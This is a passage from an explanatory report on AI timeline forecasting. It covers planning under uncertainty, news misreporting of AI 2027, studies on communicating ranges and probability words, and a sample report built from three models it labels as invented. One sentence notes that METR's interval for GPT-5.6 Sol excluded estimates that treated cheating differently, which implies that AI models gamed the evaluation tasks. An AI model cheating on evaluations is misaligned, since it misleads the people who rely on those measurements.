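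Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts to build scenarios, not as dates to plan around. They favour investments that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and its consequences would be grave.

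Other policies should wait for different kinds of evidence:

- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, before companies release them.
- Support for research and innovation should continue whatever the expected date.
- Help for workers can follow visible effects on jobs, but governments must build the means to deliver it in advance.

They also want governments to choose signs that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Recent AI models have time horizons of about a work week on METR's tasks, which suggests the first sign could appear soon. But Sarma and colleagues caution against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, because AI has already passed several remarkable ones without much change in policy.

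Preparing too late could leave dangerous systems without safeguards, while preparing too early could protect large companies from competition and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries this would prevent. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the earliest credible dates turned out to be right.

Two works on decision theory give this approach a more formal basis. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) starts with a set of scientifically motivated models and adds "unstructured" alternatives to represent ways those models could be wrong. It then ranks the options by a conservative criterion that accounts for these alternatives. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that a model is useful if decisions based on it come acceptably close to the best possible result in every condition that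 might hold, including conditions the model leaves out.

### Probabilities hidden in a plan

Planning for several futures still requires judgments about probability. A planner has to choose which scenarios to include, and leaving one out treats it as too unlikely to matter. Calling a scenario "plausible", as Sarma and colleagues do, is a rough statement of probability. Spending more on one scenario than another reflects a view about how likely each is and how much is at stake.

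For example, suppose the milestone would cause 60 units of harm if it arrived by 2030 without preparation, and preparing now would prevent all of it. Preparing is worth its cost if the probability of arrival by 2030 exceeds that cost divided by 60.

A planner who refuses to use a probability might instead minimise the largest possible regret, which is the difference between the actual result and the best result available in hindsight. The regret is the cost of preparing if the planner prepares needlessly, and 60 minus that cost if the planner fails to prepare when preparation was needed.

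| Cost of preparing | Break-even chance | Decision at 28% (average) | Decision at 21% (geometric mean) | Decision by smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 15 | 25% | Prepare | Don't prepare | Prepare |
| 20 | 33% | Don't prepare | Don't prepare | Prepare |
| 40 | 67% | Don't prepare | Don't prepare | Don't prepare |

Under the regret rule, a planner prepares whenever the cost is below 30. Someone who gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 would make the same choice in every row, so in this example choosing without a probability has the same effect as assuming one of 50%. An even more cautious planner might judge each option by the worst result that any of the three models predicts, and would then prepare at any cost below 36, as though model A's 60% were correct.

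A planner may have good reasons to be this cautious, such as harm that might be irreversible or a suspicion that all three models share an error. But regret is not a more neutral basis for action for a planner who rejects 28% as too speculative.

The break-even chance is often easier to agree on than a pooled forecast. When preparation costs 10, the planner only needs to know whether the chance exceeds 17%. It does under models A and B and in every pooled figure for 2030 calculated with equal weights, so only someone who gives most of the weight to model C has reason to object to preparing. When preparation costs 15, the decision depends on the pooling rule, so more work on the weights would be worthwhile.

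## How readers understand uncertain forecasts and how to report them

Readers can misunderstand a forecast even when the forecaster has pooled several models carefully. This happened to the AI Futures Project after it released its new model in December 2025, when newspapers reported how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*.

### What newspapers made of AI 2027

The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In a published correction, the AI Futures Project objected to three mistakes in this and other articles:

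- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post took the year that the group had once considered most likely (its mode) and compared it with the new model's output at median settings. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.
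- The same four papers presented the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's settings.

The choice of comparison makes a large difference. The table uses Kokotajlo's dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When a date is given only as a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the project does.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
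|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Mode with median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |

The papers were right that Kokotajlo's dates had moved later, which was true on either measure. But the mixed comparison makes the change in his opinion look at least a year larger than it was. The mistake about the website was similar in size, since Lifland's settings put the Automated Coder about two years later than Kokotajlo's own median at the time.

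The forecasters share the responsibility. They admit they did not report the old medians or the new mode very prominently, which made a fair comparison difficult. They had put a note on the website that the settings were Lifland's, but after the articles appeared they made Kokotajlo's the default. They also added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, which already mentioned it several times. Readers probably remember the year in the title better than any of those passages. A forecaster who updates a forecast can at least print the old and new values of the same statistic side by side.

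### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The economist Charles Manski, who wrote *Econometrics For Decision Making*, uses the term "incredible certitude" for predictions stated more precisely than the evidence allows. One of his main examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which gives a single figure for a proposed law's effect on the federal deficit over ten years. He argues that stronger assumptions produce more precise conclusions but make them less credible, so analysts should first show what follows from weak assumptions. In AI forecasting, that could mean giving the dates from every curve that fits METR's data before giving the date from one favoured curve.

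Manski also describes "duelling certitudes", in which analysts start from different assumptions and publish contradictory predictions without stating any uncertainty. A newspaper that contrasts one forecaster's predicted date of 2027 with another's of 2050 creates the same impression, even if both forecasters gave wide ranges.

Analysts sometimes defend single figures by arguing that the public dislikes uncertainty and will lose trust in anyone who admits it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that claim in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Another group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The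 third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The next table combines the results of all four experiments. It gives each effect in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the estimate. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Effect on | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a statement in words |
|---|---|---|
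| Perceived uncertainty of the number | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely reduced trust in the source. The vague statement reduced trust more, perhaps because people dislike ambiguity and a range at least limits it.

In the smaller comparisons, adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so a headline such as "AGI estimated for 2033" probably leaves the same impression as "AGI in 2033". A range with no central estimate lowered trust in the number, but the same range with a central estimate did not significantly lower it. Halving or doubling the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. They had nothing to compare the range with, so forecasters may need to say when a range is unusually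 wide.

van der Bles and colleagues repeated part of the test in a live BBC News article, with 1,531 readers. Those who saw that unemployment was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", considered the figure slightly more uncertain but trusted it no less.

These texts described the present or the past, and readers might react differently to a prediction. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested both kinds of statement in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They first showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly change trust in the source.

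They then showed 2,309 people in the UK either the past week's average daily deaths or the predicted average for the coming week. Among people who saw no statement of uncertainty, the prediction was rated as more uncertain than the past week's figure but trusted just as much. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 to the predicted 591 deaths a day did not significantly lower trust.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

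AI forecasts are also a harder case. The COVID-19 prediction was for one week ahead, and the top of its range was about three times the bottom. In Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI matching top experts, the longest wait was more than ten times the shortest. The BBC's readers already trusted the statisticians behind the unemployment figures, whereas many people suspect AI companies and campaigners of having an interest in the dates they give. The experiments support publishing ranges, but a range of several decades might still reduce trust. Some loss of trust would be reasonable anyway, because people should rely less on a number once they learn how uncertain it is.

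### Why probability words need numbers

*Verbal probabilities* explains that intelligence agencies, doctors and others often prefer to describe probabilities in words because numbers can seem falsely precise. The IPCC also uses words but defines them numerically, and psychologists have tested whether readers understand them as the IPCC intends.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 volunteers from a university community read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table defining its probability words, and others saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

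| Words | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence gave no numbers, the typical reader assigned "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. If a forecaster wrote that AGI was very unlikely by 2028 and unlikely by 2032, such a reader would miss the difference and overestimate the chance for 2028. A quarter of readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Readers' estimates tended towards 50%, which makes a forecast seem less informative than it is.

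Giving readers access to a table of definitions only slightly raised the share of their ranges that fell inside the IPCC's, from 13% to 19%. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better, though 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's definitions, down from 53%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern across 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Fordham University, where Budescu works, says that most of the study's roughly 11,000 volunteers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. In an article for SciDev.Net, Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of people understood the words as the IPCC meant them, and 40% did when the sentence included the numbers.

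Budescu told Verma and colleagues that readers' own opinions about an event may have influenced their answers, even when they could see the number. Opinions are likely to affect how people read AI forecasts too, since many readers already have strong opinions about them. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need to change the existing words because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to them. But people who misread a word usually don't know it, so they have no reason to object.

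Organisations also define probability words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" covers 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60% to 90% for NATO. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers consistently criticise using such words alone.

Forecasters can avoid false precision by giving a range instead of a single number. Budescu and colleagues recommend adding one that is as narrow as the evidence allows, such as "likely (66%–85%)". When they gave some readers narrower ranges, the readers' own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. By contrast, the width of a range barely mattered for unemployment figures. This may be because every probability lies between 0% and 100%, so readers can judge whether a range is wide, while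 a count of unemployed people has no such scale. Dates have no such scale either, which is a reason to report the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year instead of a range of years.

### Cones, bands and separate curves

Readers also misunderstand graphs. The US National Hurricane Center draws a storm's possible paths as a cone that widens with time. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that compared versions of the cone with a map of separate possible tracks. People who saw a cone expected the storm to do more damage at later times, while people who saw the tracks expected less. Those who saw a cone were also more likely to think that the storm was growing, although the cone contains no information about the storm's size.

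Padilla and colleagues ran three further experiments, the first with 182 students. They again found that people can mistake the width of the cone for the size of the storm. Separate tracks gave people a better idea of the probabilities, but people judging the danger at one spot may have given too much weight to individual tracks.

By analogy, readers of a fan chart might mistake the shaded band that widens into the future for faster progress. They might also treat a single curve as a prediction because it happens to reach the milestone in a year they care about, much as some newspapers did with *AI 2027*.

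A band can also hide how forecasts are distributed. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 480 people temperature forecasts from 22 climate models. Some saw the median with one or two shaded bands, and others saw all 22 curves or a representative nine. People who saw separate curves were better at recognising how the forecasts were distributed, particularly when they saw all 22. Those who saw bands were more likely to assume a bell curve, with most forecasts near the middle, and they perceived a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

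A single band can mislead readers when the forecasts from AI models form two clusters. If half the models predict a milestone around 2030 and the other half around 2050, the band would be centred on about 2040, a date that none of them predicts. A reader would conclude that 2040 was the most likely date and that the early 2030s were unlikely.

In a second experiment with 900 people, Zou and colleagues varied the thickness or opacity of nine curves to show their weights. Readers could still recognise the overall distribution, but very faint lines made the range seem narrower. If a forecaster fades a low-weight curve, readers may overlook an early or late date that still deserves some probability, so varying the thickness seems safer.

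Readers of several AI forecasts face estimates that are vague and also contradict one another. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, which reanalyses the data from 24 countries, noted in 2015 that no one had studied how people combine such estimates. The experiments on unemployment and COVID-19 gave readers one range from one source, so they can't show how people react when one model gives a 60% chance and another 5%. Until there is better evidence, a forecaster should publish the separate results as well as the pooled one, because readers could mistake a pooled figure alone for agreement.

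### One forecast in eight formats

The forecaster pooled the three invented models, A, B and C, and reserved a fifth of the weight for the possibility that all three were wrong. This gave a chance of 26% by 2030 and 48% by 2035. The table shows this forecast in eight formats.

| Format | The forecast in that format | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | About 2036 | The 26% chance by 2030 |
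| 80% interval | Starts before 2030, with an unknown end | Which part of the range is more likely |
| Fan chart | A band that widens with time | That the models contradict one another |
| Separate curves | One line for each model | The weights and the pooled result |
| Probabilities by fixed years | 26% by 2030, 48% by 2035 | How far apart the models are |
| Named scenarios | Fast, medium and slow | How likely each one is |
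| Conditional forecast | 26% by 2030 if nobody halts AI development | The condition |
| IPCC scales | "Unlikely" by 2030, with low confidence | That "unlikely" can mean one chance in four |

The single date assumes that the chance keeps rising after 2035 at the same rate as before. The interval needs even more guesswork, because its upper end is the date by which the chance reaches 90%, and none of the models gives results beyond 2035. Probabilities by fixed years avoid both problems. They also allow for a milestone that is never reached, and anyone can score them once those years have passed. Their main weakness is that the forecaster chooses the years, and a report that gave only the chance by 2030 would omit most of what the models predict.

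A report should give an interval's probability and explain where the interval comes from. One of three specialists Zou and colleagues interviewed said that people who see a range often don't know whether it covers every result or is a statistical summary. The report should also name any decision that could move the whole range. For instance, METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol excluded both estimates that METR calculated by treating cheating differently.

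Readers also infer precision from the number of digits. A METR author wrote that he had no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, yet METR published it as 4 hours 49 minutes. The data support nothing more precise than "about 5 hours, plausibly 2 to 20." Reporting it that way might also discourage readers from making much of a new AI model that scores 10% above the last one, a difference the METR author considers hardly worth attention.

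Named scenarios can present several possible futures when nobody trusts a single probability distribution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does this for the years up to 2030, describing a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible. Without probabilities, though, readers may treat the scenarios as equally likely or choose the one they prefer. Another of the specialists interviewed by Zou and colleagues said that people often look at only one scenario because they have no time for more. Forecasters can attach rough probabilities to scenarios, as the experts and superforecasters did for very fast progress in the pilot study cited in the same publication.

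A conditional forecast is useful if readers can undo the condition. Suppose the 26% assumes that nobody halts AI development. If the forecaster gives a halt a 15% chance, and thinks it would cut the chance of the milestone by 2030 to 10%, the unconditional chance is

0.85 × 26% + 0.15 × 10% ≈ 24%

Publishing both figures lets readers who disagree about the chance of a halt substitute their own.

### Likelihood and confidence

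The IPCC rates findings separately for likelihood, which is the probability of an outcome, and confidence, which is a judgement of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. American climate scientists use the same system. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government finding that extreme high temperatures are "virtually certain" to become more frequent and intense, with "high confidence".

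AI forecasters could use this distinction, because two forecasts of 26% may rest on very different evidence. One might come from a method with a long record of accuracy, and the other from a guess about an untested equation.

But the IPCC's likelihoods don't all mean the same thing. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates some with Bayesian statistics and others with frequentist methods, which define probability differently. He concludes that they express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method. Probabilities of AI milestones also vary in meaning, since some are the share of simulation runs that reach the milestone, some are survey medians, and some are a forecaster's all-things-considered judgement. A report should state which kind it gives.

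Readers of AI forecasts may also take "low confidence" in a 26% chance as a reason to ignore it, although the true chance could as easily be higher as lower. Forecasters can avoid this by expressing their confidence as a range showing how far new evidence would move the forecast. If one forecaster would move from 26% to between 22% and 33% after next year's results, and another from 26% to between 5% and 70%, readers can see that the second forecast is far less settled.

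### A model report

The following report combines these formats for the three invented models. Its milestone, its description of model A and its test for next year are also invented.

> **Can AI complete month-long software projects by 2030 or 2035?** This forecast gives the chance that an AI system will complete at least 25 of 50 software projects without human help, as judged by an independent evaluator. Each project takes an experienced engineer about a month. The forecast covers what AI can do, not whether companies will use it, and assumes that no government or company halts AI development. The chance is about 26%, or one in four, by the end of 2030 and about 48% by the end of 2035, which leaves a 52% chance that it will happen later or never. The forecast is based on three models that disagree widely. For 2030 and 2035, model A gives 60% and 85%, model B gives 20% and 50%, and model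 C gives 5% and 20%. Their average makes up 80% of the forecast. The other 20% allows for all three being wrong and uses the forecaster's own guesses of 15% and 35%. The most important assumption is how much AI will speed up its own development, and only model A includes a strong effect. Using model A alone for the 80% would raise the chances to 51% and 75%, while leaving it out would lower them to 13% and 35%. The next useful evidence will come at the end of next year. If an AI system has completed ten of the projects by then, the chances will rise to about 33% and 56%. If none has, they will fall to about 22% and 44%. This is the first edition, and later editions will print these probabilities beside the new ones.

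We calculated the figures for next year by updating the models' weights as in the earlier weighting example, assuming that the reserve stays at 20% either way.

A newspaper could reduce this to "AI won't replace software engineers until 2036, researchers say". The year is close to the forecast's median, but the headline presents a roughly even chance as a certainty and leaves out the one-in-four chance by 2030. It also replaces a test of ability with a claim about jobs, and omits the assumption that nobody halts AI development. Someone planning retraining programmes might conclude there are ten safe years left.

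A short headline can still be accurate: "One-in-four chance that AI can do month-long software projects by 2030, forecasters say". It gives the right milestone, a probability and a year that readers can check, though it omits the later date and the disagreement between the models.
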